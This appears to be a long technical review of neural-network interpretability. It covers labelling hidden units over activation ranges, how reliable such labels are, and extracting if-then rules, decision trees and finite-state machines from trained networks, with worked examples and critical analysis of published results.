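La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, objected that a single high threshold leaves most of a unit's behaviour undescribed. They divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a separate formula for each, counting only the activations within that range.

The limits came from K-means, a clustering method that groups nearby values. The researchers preferred it to fixed quantiles because a quantile boundary could split the activations for one concept, such as cars, between two ranges. On the ten pictures, K-means with three clusters groups the eight non-zero activations as follows:

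- 0.85 to 0.95: the bus, the bicycle and the car, which "visible wheel" describes.
- 0.40 to 0.60: the train, the table and the clock, which "man-made thing AND NOT visible wheel" describes.
- 0.05 to 0.10: the dog and the tree, which none of the three names fits.

K-means groups activations by value, not meaning, so a range may not correspond to a concept. The train is in the same range as the table only because their activations are close. The number of clusters is also a choice. La Rosa and colleagues settled on five because using ten or fifteen mostly repeated the same labels over several ranges.

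Searching five ranges would have taken too long with ordinary beam search, which needed about an hour per unit for one range. The researchers used the sizes and outlines of the labelled regions to estimate how high each formula's IoU could be, and skipped formulas that could not have the highest IoU. This cut the average number of full IoU calculations from about 39,700 to 129, and the time to under two minutes.

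The main experiment used the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes, with formulas of up to three concepts. The table gives averages for each range. Its last two columns show, for the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-161, how many of 128 randomly chosen units had "unspecialised" activations in that range.

| Range | IoU | Precision | Recall | Unspecialised, ResNet-18 | Unspecialised, DenseNet-161 |
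|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% | 5% |

Although the lowest range had the best IoU scores, its names were the least informative. Its formulas were mostly lists of colours and very common things, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few formulas recurred across units. La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks and found formulas of this kind in every range. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations are effectively random. They called a range unspecialised if it had such a label. This check is simple and valuable, because the lowest range would have looked like the best understood if judged by IoU alone.

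The DenseNet figures suggest that whether an activation is specialised depends on how close it is to zero. The ResNet layer uses the rectified linear function, so its weakest activations are in range 1. The DenseNet layer does not, so its activations can be negative and those near zero fall in the middle range. Strongly negative activations were rarely unspecialised, so a rule that counts only high activations would miss them.

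The researchers also varied a single cut from the top 0.5% to the top 50%, using 100 units. As they lowered the cut, they got more colour names and fewer object names. Size alone does not explain this, since regions labelled with colours and those labelled with objects have similar average areas. Ranges of the same width at the bottom of the scale also gave a different mix of names. La Rosa and colleagues take this as evidence that units recognise different concepts at different levels of activation. But part of the increase in colour names could arise because low cuts let in unspecialised activations, whose default labels are mostly colours.

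In the ResNet, the remaining ranges often became more specific as activation rose. One unit responded to streets across these ranges, but in narrower contexts at higher activations. Lower activations also tended to correspond to an object's surroundings, and higher activations to the object itself. Other units responded to unrelated subjects in different ranges, such as one whose ranges had labels about windmills, closets and amusement parks.

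The researchers inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range, though they note that this judgement is subjective. Mu and Andreas found 31% using only the highest activations. The comparison is uneven because five formulas, one for each activation range, give more chances for a mismatch than one. If each formula independently had a 31% chance of mixing unrelated concepts, 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84% of units would have at least one that did. The ranges are certainly not independent, but the calculation shows that a figure near 85% could arise even if weak activations mix unrelated concepts no more often than strong ones.

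Whether a unit counts as polysemic also depends on the definition. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a later thesis on the same method, excludes default labels and calls a unit polysemic if the label for at least one range mixes unrelated concepts. Taken literally, this would not count a unit as polysemic if it had a coherent but different label in every range, though the 2023 definition would count that unit as responding to unrelated concepts.

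### Do weak activations matter?

Weak activations could reasonably be left unnamed if the network didn't use them, but it uses activations across the whole scale. La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the other ranges changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so the very highest activations have an effect out of proportion to their number.

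Oikarinen and Weng found a similar result by removing the units of ResNet-50 one at a time. For each image, they measured how much each removal changed the network's accuracy and error, then calculated what share of a unit's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

| Most active images included | Share of the unit's effect |
|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 10% |
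| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 77% |

The 0.03% in the first row is the share made up by the 15 images that MILAN, an earlier method for describing units in words, uses for each unit. The second row corresponds to the 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses with one of its measures of resemblance. Names based on so few images do not cover more than 98% of the effect. But these images had about eight times as much effect as an average image, so they are a sensible place to start. The measure of effect also adds up the sizes of all changes regardless of direction, so many small and possibly meaningless changes could make weak activations look more important than they are.

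### Ranges for known concepts

Several recent methods start from labelled inputs and measure where each concept falls on a unit's activation scale. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied language models on texts with known categories, such as news articles about world affairs, sports, business, or science and technology. Each unit's activations for a given category roughly followed a normal distribution. In the units most active for a category, the distributions for different categories had different means and overlapped less than in other units.

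The NeuronLens method assigns each category the range of activations within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean. One unit in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model released in 2024, was mainly associated with science and technology. Articles with activations near that category's mean were about topics such as computer chips. Those near the upper end of the range were closer to business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the lower end were closer to sport and world affairs. No single threshold could separate the technology articles from the rest, because they lie in the middle of the scale.

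The researchers tested the ranges by trying to make the models unable to recognise one category. They selected the units most active for that category (50% of a late layer in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama) and set them to zero either always or only when their activation fell within the category's range. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and texts | Target category, whole units | Target category, ranges | Other categories, whole units | Other categories, ranges |
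|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87 | 85 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | 81 | 78 | 15 | 2 |
| Llama, news | 93 | 94 | 66 | 48 |
| Llama, encyclopedia articles | 99 | 99 | 91 | 66 |

Zeroing units only within a range of activations damaged the target category almost as much as zeroing them always, and it damaged the other categories less. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. The separation is quite good in GPT-2, but in Llama accuracy on the other categories still fell by about half to two thirds, so the ranges hardly isolate one concept there. Some of the improvement was to be expected, since zeroing a unit only some of the time changes fewer activations.

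Overlap between the categories' activation ranges explains much of the remaining damage. Suppose a unit's activations for two categories are both normally distributed, with the same spread and means two standard deviations apart. About 69% of the activations for one category then fall within the range assigned to the other, even though the two curves look fairly distinct. The ranges stop overlapping only when the means are at least five standard deviations apart. Narrower ranges would separate the categories better but would miss more of the target.

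*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares activation distributions instead of using fixed ranges. For each unit, it measures how much the distributions for every pair of languages overlap. It then splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. The smaller group becomes the unit's candidate set, on the assumption that languages with unusual activations are most strongly associated with the unit. If a unit is active for every language except one, this method could wrongly select the language for which the unit is inactive.

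Other recent work still concentrates on the highest activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) collects the texts that activate a unit most, uses language-model agents to group them by meaning, then describes each group. This can separate two meanings with equally high activations, which activation ranges cannot do, but it misses meanings that appear only at lower activations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) keeps the activation clusters of the 2023 method but no longer limits names to a fixed list. Its visual comparison of the two approaches covers the highest cluster.

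### How often is an active unit's label right?

Someone who reads a unit's label while the network is in use needs to know how likely the label is to be true when the unit is active. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler addressed this in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* for the scene classifier whose units they had labelled by concept induction. They took the top three labels for each unit and counted how many web images found with other labels activated the unit. They repeated the count for activations above zero and above 20%, 40% and 60% of the unit's maximum.

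Unit 0, labelled "building", was active on 89% of building images and 72% of other images. At the higher cuts, the share of other images that activated it fell to 40%, 12% and 2%. The authors call these shares error margins. For unit 62, labelled "buffet", the share was 12.4% at the 20% cut. They conclude that an activation above this cut means the image shows a buffet, and that this is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases.

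This conclusion does not follow. The unit activates on 12.4% of images without a buffet, but the chance that a detection is wrong is the share of activating images that have no buffet, which also depends on how common buffets are.

The building unit shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show a building. The unit is active for about 89 of these, and for about 651 (72.3%) of the 900 images without a building. So only 89 of the 740 images that activate it, or 12%, show a building. Since 10% of all the images show one, knowing that the unit is active provides almost no information about whether an image shows a building.

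A higher cut should help, but the published table doesn't show by how much. It gives the share of building images that activate the unit only for the lowest cut. That share can't rise as the cut rises, so 89% is an upper limit for the other cuts, and it yields the following limits if one image in ten shows a building:

| Cut | Other images above it | Buildings among all images above it |
|---|---|---|
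| Above zero | 72.3% | 12% |
| Above 20% of the maximum | 39.6% | at most 20% |
| Above 40% | 12.0% | at most 45% |
| Above 60% | 2.3% | at most 81% |

The true values at the higher cutoffs are probably much lower. Unit 0's average activation was only slightly higher for images of buildings than for other images, so a cutoff that excludes most other images would presumably exclude most images of buildings too.

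By the same calculation, at least 57% of buffet detections are wrong if one image in ten shows a buffet, and at least 94% are wrong if one in a hundred does. The error rate would be near 12.4% only if about half of all images showed a buffet.

The figures for "building" may be too pessimistic. The other images came from searches for other labels, including "skyscraper" and "road", so many of them probably show buildings. The second test used the 1,050 ADE20K scenes with the crowdworkers' added labels. It required unit 0 and unit 63, another unit associated with buildings, to be active together. Both were active on 43% of the other web images but only 11% of the ADE20K scenes without a building.

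Combining units also helped on the web images. Unit 22, labeled "skyscraper", was active on 99% of skyscraper images and 55% of others. All four units associated with skyscrapers were active together on 81% of skyscraper images and 13% of others. If one image in ten shows a skyscraper, about 17% of the images that activate unit 22 show one, compared with about 41% of the images that activate all four units. However, requiring all four to be active misses nearly a fifth of the skyscraper images.

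The evidence from the ADE20K scenes is mixed, although Dalal and colleagues say it confirms their error margins. At the 40% cut, the share of other images that activated the units was lower on ADE20K for 18 of the 33 labels and higher for 15. For "crosswalk", it rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. Using a statistical test, they still counted 21 of the 33 margins as confirmed at this cut. They then tested only the confirmed margins and found a decrease, which is unsurprising because most of these margins had been selected for showing one.

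### Choosing a cut

In their 2026 article, Dalal and colleagues call the 80% and 20% cuts for concept induction "our best guess", based on experimental observations. The high cut should ensure that most positive examples clearly show the concept, and the low cut should limit the negative examples to images with little or no activation. They describe the cuts for the error margins as a heuristic balance between sensitivity (catching images of the concept) and specificity (rejecting the rest).

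The reasoning about negative examples is fair, since the rule produces two well-separated groups. The claim about positive examples, however, assumes that the strongest activations show the concept most clearly, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test. For the ResNet-50 unit that responds to both snow and dogs, the strongest activations show one concept clearly, but the rule would hide the other.

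A more principled choice of cut would depend on how people will use the label. Someone searching for every image of a building can accept many false alarms and should choose a low cut, while someone who wants to trust the label whenever the unit is active needs a high one. Choosing that high cut requires knowing how common the concept is where the network will be used, and how often inputs with and without the concept exceed each cut.

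For example, if one image in ten shows a building and the label must be right 90% of the time, exceeding the cut must raise the odds of a building from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. Building images would therefore have to exceed the cut 81 times as often as other images. For unit 0, the ratio is about 1.2 at the lowest cut and at most 39 at the highest, so none of the four cuts is good enough. In such a case, it may be best not to use the label at all.

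Optimising a single cut makes little sense if the purpose is to describe what the unit does. Reporting the best name at many cuts, together with the IoU ceiling at each one and the result for an untrained network, would be more informative. A name that, unlike "vehicle", remains the best over a wide range of cuts depends less on which cut the researcher chooses.

Even then, the boundary is usually set by the observer rather than built into the network. The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, so activations of 0.49 and 0.51 have almost the same effect, although only 0.51 counts as "active" with a cutoff of 0.5. A rectified linear unit does have one real boundary, at zero, but for unit 0 that was the least informative cutoff.

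## Can a network's decisions be written as rules over hidden units?

Given a cut-off above which each hidden unit counts as active, a researcher can try to describe a network by if-then rules, such as "if units 3 and 7 are active and unit 12 is not, the picture shows a street". Searching a trained network for such rules is called rule extraction. The weighted conditionals of Giordano and Theseider Dupré keep every weight, so they are as large as the network. Extracted rules leave out most of the detail, which makes them shorter but only approximately correct.

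Researchers score the rules on accuracy, the share of inputs for which the rules give the correct answer, and fidelity, the share for which they give the same answer as the network. If the network labels a bus as a house, faithful rules do too.

Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, use two terms from the 1990s for the main approaches to extracting rules from a network. Decompositional methods write separate rules for parts of the network, such as single units. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs. Some methods combine the two.

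### Rules for a single unit

Suppose a unit has three inputs, A, B and C, each of which is on (1) or off (0). Each input has a weight of 3, the bias is −4.5, and the activation function is logistic.

| Inputs on | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.99 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit is active when at least two of the three inputs are on. Writing this condition without "at least two" takes three rules: A and B, A and C, or B and C.

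Early decompositional programs found such rules by testing subsets of a unit's incoming connections. A subset gives a rule if its weights are enough to activate the unit whatever the other inputs are. A and B give a rule because together they contribute 6, which outweighs the bias of −4.5. A, B and C together would also activate the unit, but the shorter rules already cover that case.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra connection, and the number of rules can be just as unmanageable. A unit that turns on when at least 10 of its 20 equally weighted inputs are on has 184,756 rules with ten conditions each. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) mentions an earlier program that allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one output unit.

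Subset search is still in use. AIhub's *TELL explaining neural networks using logic* (2025) describes a version that sorts the weights from largest to smallest before searching. If the sum of the three largest weights is too small, the sum of any other three is too, so a program can skip every set of three. Sorting saves time, but it cannot reduce the number of rules needed to describe a unit.

### The M-of-N method

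Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the rules from subset search were fragments of a single condition of the form "at least M of these N". Their method, MofN, looks for such conditions directly:

1. Group each unit's incoming connections by similar weight.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that cannot affect whether the unit is active, or that never matter for a training example.
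4. Retrain the biases while keeping the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when the units are active.
5. Write one rule per unit, which compares a weighted count of its conditions with a threshold.
6. Simplify the rule to plain "M of N" conditions where possible.

One of their examples is a unit with three connections of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. Suppose the total must exceed 11 for the unit to activate. One heavy connection and all four light ones total only 10.5, but two heavy ones total 12.2. The light connections therefore never change the outcome, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

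The researchers tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the expression of a gene begins, among 106 sequences. The other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. On new examples, the accuracy of the rules did not differ significantly from that of the networks in either task. Fidelity, which they measured on the training examples, was as follows:

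| Task and method | Overall | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, subset search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, subset search | 86% | 87% | 38% |

(The 99% must be slightly too high, since an average of 98% and 10% cannot exceed 98%.)

The last column probably rests on few cases, because the networks made few mistakes on examples they had trained on. Still, the rules reproduced the networks' correct answers far better than their wrong ones, so they would be poor at predicting when a network fails. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes small weights that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. This would explain why the rules were sometimes more accurate than the network, but every network mistake that the rules correct also lowers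 their fidelity.

MofN's rules were much easier to read than those from subset search. For the promoter task, subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions. The MofN set printed in the paper for the same task has nine rules, extracted from a network with about 3,000 connections.

### Why the units already had names

MofN works on networks that a companion program, KBANN, builds from experts' rules. KBANN creates a unit for each term in the rules. It gives large weights to the connections that the rules require and adds others with small weights, so that training can correct the rules. For promoters, the biologists' rules required contact at two sites, "minus 35" and "minus 10", and a suitable twist of the DNA. The network therefore had a hidden unit for "minus 35" before training began.

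This starting point supplies the names for the extracted rules. It also helps with the method's first step, because the weights in such networks tend to stay in loose groups during training. A network with random starting weights has neither advantage, and Towell and Shavlik list the need for a knowledge-based network as a limitation.

They also have to assume that training does not change the meaning of the units much. They found meanings "usually quite stable", but warn that a network without a unit for some necessary concept will adapt an existing unit to cover it. Even in their own example, training changed what the units responded to. The biologists' rules required a perfect match at each site and recognised none of the 53 promoters. After training, a partial match was enough to activate the "minus 35" unit, and the network had learned to ignore the rules about the twist. The name "minus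 35" still refers to the right place on the DNA, but the unit responds to many more sequences than it did before training.

### Extraction by queries

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, avoid hidden units altogether. Their program, TREPAN, uses the network's answers to build a decision tree, a series of questions about the input in which each answer leads to another question or to a final classification. The tree grows as follows:

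1. The program runs the training examples through the network and replaces their labels with the network's answers.
2. For each open branch, it multiplies the share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those that the tree gets wrong, compared with the network. It extends the branch with the highest product.
3. It invents additional inputs that would reach this branch and gets the network's answers for them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases from which to choose the next question.
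4. It picks the question that best separates the network's answers. The question can have the form "are at least M of these N conditions true?"
5. It closes a branch when nearly all inputs there get the same answer, and stops when the tree has 15 questions.

The table compares TREPAN on test examples with the networks and with C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data.

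| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees averaged only 9 to 12 questions and were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, though the difference was not significant for promoters.

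The tree's fidelity for promoters is less impressive than it looks. Two classifiers with accuracies of 90.6% and 87.6% would agree on about 81% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated, because both are usually right. The fidelity and the two accuracies also imply that the tree repeated only about 40% of the network's mistakes. For the votes in Congress, the same calculation implies that the tree repeated about 83% of them, so it seems to have captured much more of the behavior specific to that network.

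A possible weakness of TREPAN is that it sets each feature's value separately when it generates inputs, so some combinations may never occur in reality. However, it works with any classifier, and its conditions refer to inputs whose meanings people already know. Because the conditions refer only to inputs, the tree doesn't describe what the hidden units do.

### Where true and false are not enough

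Rules over hidden units treat each unit as either true or false, but the next layer receives the actual activation. For example, a later unit could add the activations of two copies of the unit with three inputs, each with its own A, B and C, and become active only if the sum exceeds 1.7.

If both hidden units count as true, a rule that replaces each activation with 1 gives a sum of 2 and predicts that the later unit is active. But when exactly two inputs are on, each hidden unit outputs only 0.82, so the sum is 1.64 and the later unit stays inactive.

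| Inputs on in each group | Actual sum | Later unit | Prediction of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.17 | inactive | inactive |
| 2 and 2 | 1.64 | inactive | active |
| 2 and 3 | 1.81 | active | active |
| 3 and 3 | 1.98 | active | active |

The six inputs have 64 possible combinations. The rule is wrong for nine of them, so its fidelity is 55/64, or 86%, if all combinations are equally common. But all nine errors are among the 16 combinations for which the rule predicts activity, so more than half of those predictions are wrong. Each hidden unit's own rule, "at least 2 of 3", is always correct, and the errors appear only when the rules are chained.

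A simpler rule is correct: the later unit is active when at least five of the six inputs are on. This rule is stated in terms of the inputs, not the hidden units, and TREPAN could in principle find it because it is an M-of-N test.

Towell and Shavlik assume that activations are close to 0 or 1, and point out that a steeper logistic function can make this true. Multiplying the totals in the example by 5 makes the rule correct by changing the network. Two inputs then produce an activation of 0.999, and the later unit becomes active as the rule predicts.

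### Sound rules and what they miss

A method is sound if every rule it returns always holds for the network, and complete if its rules cover everything the network does. For the unit with three inputs, the rule "if A and B are on, the unit is active" is sound but incomplete on its own, because it leaves out the other two pairs. Rules can have high fidelity even if the method that produced them is neither sound nor complete.

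Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, developed an extraction method and proved it sound. The method puts the possible inputs in a partial order, so it can infer the network's output for many inputs from its output for one. In the simplest case, where all weights are positive, if inputs A and B are enough to activate a unit, turning on C cannot deactivate it, so the method does not need to test all three together.

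The method is provably sound and complete for a class of networks termed regular. Most networks are not regular but contain regular subnetworks, so the method extracts rules from each subnetwork and combines them in a way that keeps them sound. In an earlier report with the same title, D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) acknowledge that completeness has to be given up for networks that are not regular.

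Caution can make rules incomplete, and in the extreme case an empty set of rules is sound but useless. In the example with the 1.7 threshold, suppose a method uses only the fact that an active hidden unit outputs at least 0.82. Two active units then guarantee a sum of only 1.64, so the method can't establish that the later unit is active. Leaving out the rule keeps the set sound, but the set then misses the seven input combinations for which the later unit is active.

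Validity interval analysis, which Thrun introduced in 1995, works with ranges instead of truth values. If all three inputs of one hidden unit and at least two inputs of the other are on, the sum is at least 1.81, which is enough for a valid rule. Craven and Shavlik note that the technique can verify an M-of-N rule, but that Thrun had no search procedure for finding a concise set of rules.

Checking every input would completely describe any network with finitely many possible inputs, but this is rarely feasible. Each promoter example has 57 positions with four possible letters, so there are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences. Methods that examine one unit at a time have fewer combinations to check, but subset search still takes exponential time in the number of connections. MofN takes time roughly proportional to the cube of that number, but it has to average the weights and give up any guarantee.

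### Networks designed for translation

Some researchers start with networks that are easier to turn into logic. A neural disjunctive normal form model has a layer of units that approximate AND, followed by a layer of units that approximate OR. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) explains that the design constrains the bias of an ordinary unit so that the unit acts as one or the other.

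For an AND unit with inputs of 1 (true) or −1 (false), the bias is the largest absolute weight minus the sum of all absolute weights. If all the weights equal w, the weighted inputs plus the bias total w when every condition holds. One violated condition lowers the total by 2w to −w, so the unit becomes inactive, as a logical AND requires. This pattern does not hold when the weights are unequal.

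Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, give the example of an AND unit with weights −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. Its bias is 6 − 18 = −12. When all five conditions hold, the total is 6. If one of the three conditions with weight ±2 fails, the total drops to 2 and the unit stays active, but if two of them fail, it drops to −2 and the unit is no longer active. The unit therefore needs both conditions with weight −6 and at least two of the other three.

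The usual translation removes weights below some threshold and treats the rest as equally important. Here it can produce two rules:

- Keeping all five conditions gives a rule that is true for one of the 32 possible inputs.
- Keeping only the two heavy conditions gives a rule that is true for eight.

The unit is active for four of the 32 inputs. Baugh and colleagues consider the five-condition rule the best that thresholding can produce. The rule agrees with the unit on 29 inputs, or 91%, but misses three of the four that activate it.

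Their remedy, disentanglement, splits the unit into several smaller AND units, each of which translates exactly into one rule. The example has three, one for each pair of light conditions. For inputs that are strictly true or false, the rules provably match the original unit. The table shows how much the F1 score fell when the researchers translated trained models into logic.

| Dataset | Loss with thresholding | Loss with disentanglement |
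|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.316 | 0.029 |
| Budding yeast genes | 0.159 | 0.007 |
| Car evaluation | 0.122 | 0.027 |
| Monk (an artificial problem) | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Forest cover types | 0.036 | 0.043 |

Disentanglement did better on nine of the study's ten datasets. The exception was forest cover, where another network first had to convert the inputs into predicates (statements that are true or false of an input), so the predicates' values were not strictly true or false.

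The rules can also be compact. On one dataset, the translated model had about 28 rules and an F1 score of 0.86, while an ordinary decision tree had more than 31,000 branches and scored 0.87.

Disentanglement doesn't solve the problem of intermediate activations, which occurs in one of Baugh and colleagues' own models. Two AND units had activations of −0.52 and 0.54, which made an OR unit active with an output of 0.17. Rounding them to −1 and 1 changed the OR unit's output to −0.70, making it inactive, although neither AND unit had changed its truth value. Baugh and colleagues therefore disentangle only the AND layer and still use thresholding for the OR layer. The running time of disentanglement also grows exponentially with the number of inputs a unit uses.

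### Image networks

ERIC, a method by Townsend and colleagues, extracts rules from image networks that were not designed for logic. It turns each channel of a convolutional layer into a true-or-false variable. The variable is true for an image if the sum of the absolute values in the channel's activation map is above the average sum over all training images.

For the unit from the ten pictures, this cut-off would be 0.43, which is low enough to make "man-made thing" the best name.

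A procedure similar to C4.5 then learns rules that predict one layer's variables, or the final classification, from the layer below. The conditions can be negative, as in "channel 6 is not active". Because the procedure learns these rules from examples rather than from the network's weights, this part of the method resembles TREPAN applied to hidden units.

The researchers tested ERIC on photographs of roads. For desert roads, driveways and forest roads, the network's test accuracy was 90.2%. The extracted program had 31 rules and 171 conditions in total, and its test accuracy was 81.6%. These accuracies imply only that the program's fidelity, the share of test images on which it gave the same answer as the network, was between 72% and 91%.

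NeSyFOLD, a later system by Parth Padalkar, Huaduo Wang and Gopal Gupta, also turns the channels of an image network into the predicates of a logic program. It names the predicates automatically from labelled image regions, much as Network Dissection does, whereas Townsend and colleagues labelled the channels by hand.

### Rules from a transformer

Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extended rule extraction to transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. Their method chooses a threshold for each unit and output class by maximising what they call purity:

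purity = share of the class's inputs at or above the threshold + share of all other inputs below it

A unit that separates a class perfectly has a purity of 2, and a useless one has a purity of about 1. For each class, the method keeps the units with the highest purity and records which of them are active for each example. Each distinct pattern of active units becomes a rule, and a decision tree then reduces the number of rules.

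On four small benchmarks, NEUROLOGIC's fidelity was between 90% and 93%, with about 4 to 11 rules on average. An older method, ECLAIRE, reached 87% to 95% but needed between 30 and 392 rules. NEUROLOGIC's result on a breast cancer dataset means little, however, because its rules were 90.7% accurate and always predicting the more common tumour type would be 91.3% accurate.

Alsowail (2026) also reports short rule sets for medical data, with four rules giving 92% accuracy for breast cancer and eight giving 73% for diabetes.

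The transformer was DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters. It had been trained to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad, and its accuracy was 80.59%. Geng and colleagues extracted a separate set of rules from each layer.

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 |
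| 4 | 66.9% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

The rules from the last layer are almost exactly as accurate as the model, but this again compares accuracy, not fidelity. In principle, two classifiers with these accuracies could agree on as few as 61% of the tweets.

Even if the agreement is close, the last layer is the easiest place to find good rules. The average purity there was about 1.8, which is the purity of, for example, a unit that is active for 90% of sad tweets and inactive for 90% of the others. A rule over such units is close to "if the units that respond to sad tweets are active, the tweet is sad". Earlier layers have already done most of the processing needed to recognise sadness, and such rules were much less accurate there.

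### Recurrent networks as state machines

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and feeds its hidden activations back into itself, so these activations carry information about what it has read. Researchers have tried to describe such networks as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of states, and its current state and each new symbol determine its next state. For example, a machine with two states, "even" and "odd", can track whether a sequence contains an even number of 1s.

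To extract a finite-state machine from a network, a researcher usually divides the possible hidden activations into regions and treats each region as a state. Kolen argues in *Fool's Gold* that the extracted machine can depend more on this division than on the network.

One problem is that two points in the same region can later produce different outputs. A simple system from Kolen's paper repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. An observer sees A if the number is in the lowest third, B in the middle third and C in the highest. Starting from 0.10, the output is A, A, B, C, B. Starting from 0.11, it is A, A, B, C, C. An observer who treats the two starting points as one state will conclude that the system behaves randomly, although it follows an exact rule. Using smaller regions only delays the problem. Kolen also built a recurrent network with three state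 units in which a thousand almost identical starting points eventually spread out in the same way.

His other example is a dot on a rotating wheel. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes "r" if it is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. Each turn gives a string such as "rrrlll", with nearly equal numbers of both letters. Across wheels of all speeds, the strings have no maximum length, so no finite-state machine can recognise them all, because it would have to count without limit. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, describing the strings requires an even more powerful kind of grammar, though the dot moves in the same way.

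The wheel example is a weaker objection to studying a single network than it seems. One wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different strings, or seven with three regions, which a finite-state machine can easily recognise. The unlimited counting comes from combining many wheels.

*The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) gives a more direct reply. It proves that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation, its activations must be organised to mimic the smallest deterministic machine for that computation. This is partly because two sequences that require different answers later on cannot lead to exactly the same hidden activations. The states in such a network are therefore more than a product of the observer's choices.

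Casey's theorem applies only if the network performs a finite-state computation. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén agree that recurrent networks can represent a machine's states as regions of activation space, but show that these networks can also learn languages that no finite-state machine can process. A finite-state machine extracted from such a network may work on short sequences but fail on longer ones.

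Later methods rely less on where the activations lie. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici divide up a network's behaviour without regard to its layout or weights in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*. This is closer to the standard definition that Kolen defends, by which two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) extracted faithful machines from networks trained on each of the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark. A finite-state machine can recognise all of these languages, so the experiment confirms that extraction works where Casey's condition can hold, but does not test the cases that worry Kolen.

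Kolen doesn't object to extraction if the machine is the goal and the researcher discards the network afterwards. In that case, it only matters whether the machine performs its task.

### A faithful rule with the wrong name

Fidelity measures whether rules over hidden units give the same answers as the network, and it doesn't depend on the units' names. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge this about ERIC, whose programs work the same way whatever labels people give the channels.

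Suppose a network answers "transport" exactly when the unit from the ten pictures has an activation above 0.5. The rule "if the unit is active, answer 'transport'" then has a fidelity of 100%. To test the English version of the rule, one can replace the unit's activation with a person's judgement of whether the named concept is in the picture:

| Name of the unit | Fidelity of the rule with activations | Fidelity of the rule in English |
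|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 100% | 100% |
| Visible wheel | 100% | 90% (wrong for the train) |
| Man-made thing | 100% | 80% (wrong for the table and the clock) |

A rule can also be wrong even when its hidden units are named accurately. In the example with the 1.7 threshold, "at least 2 of 3 inputs are on" is a perfect name for each hidden unit at a cut-off of 0.5, but the rule that combines the units is often wrong.

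Geng and colleagues similarly masked words in sad tweets one at a time and noted which ones, when masked, made an active rule false. In the first layers, these were mostly common words such as "the" and "of". In the last layer, they were words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", together with a rough position in the sentence.

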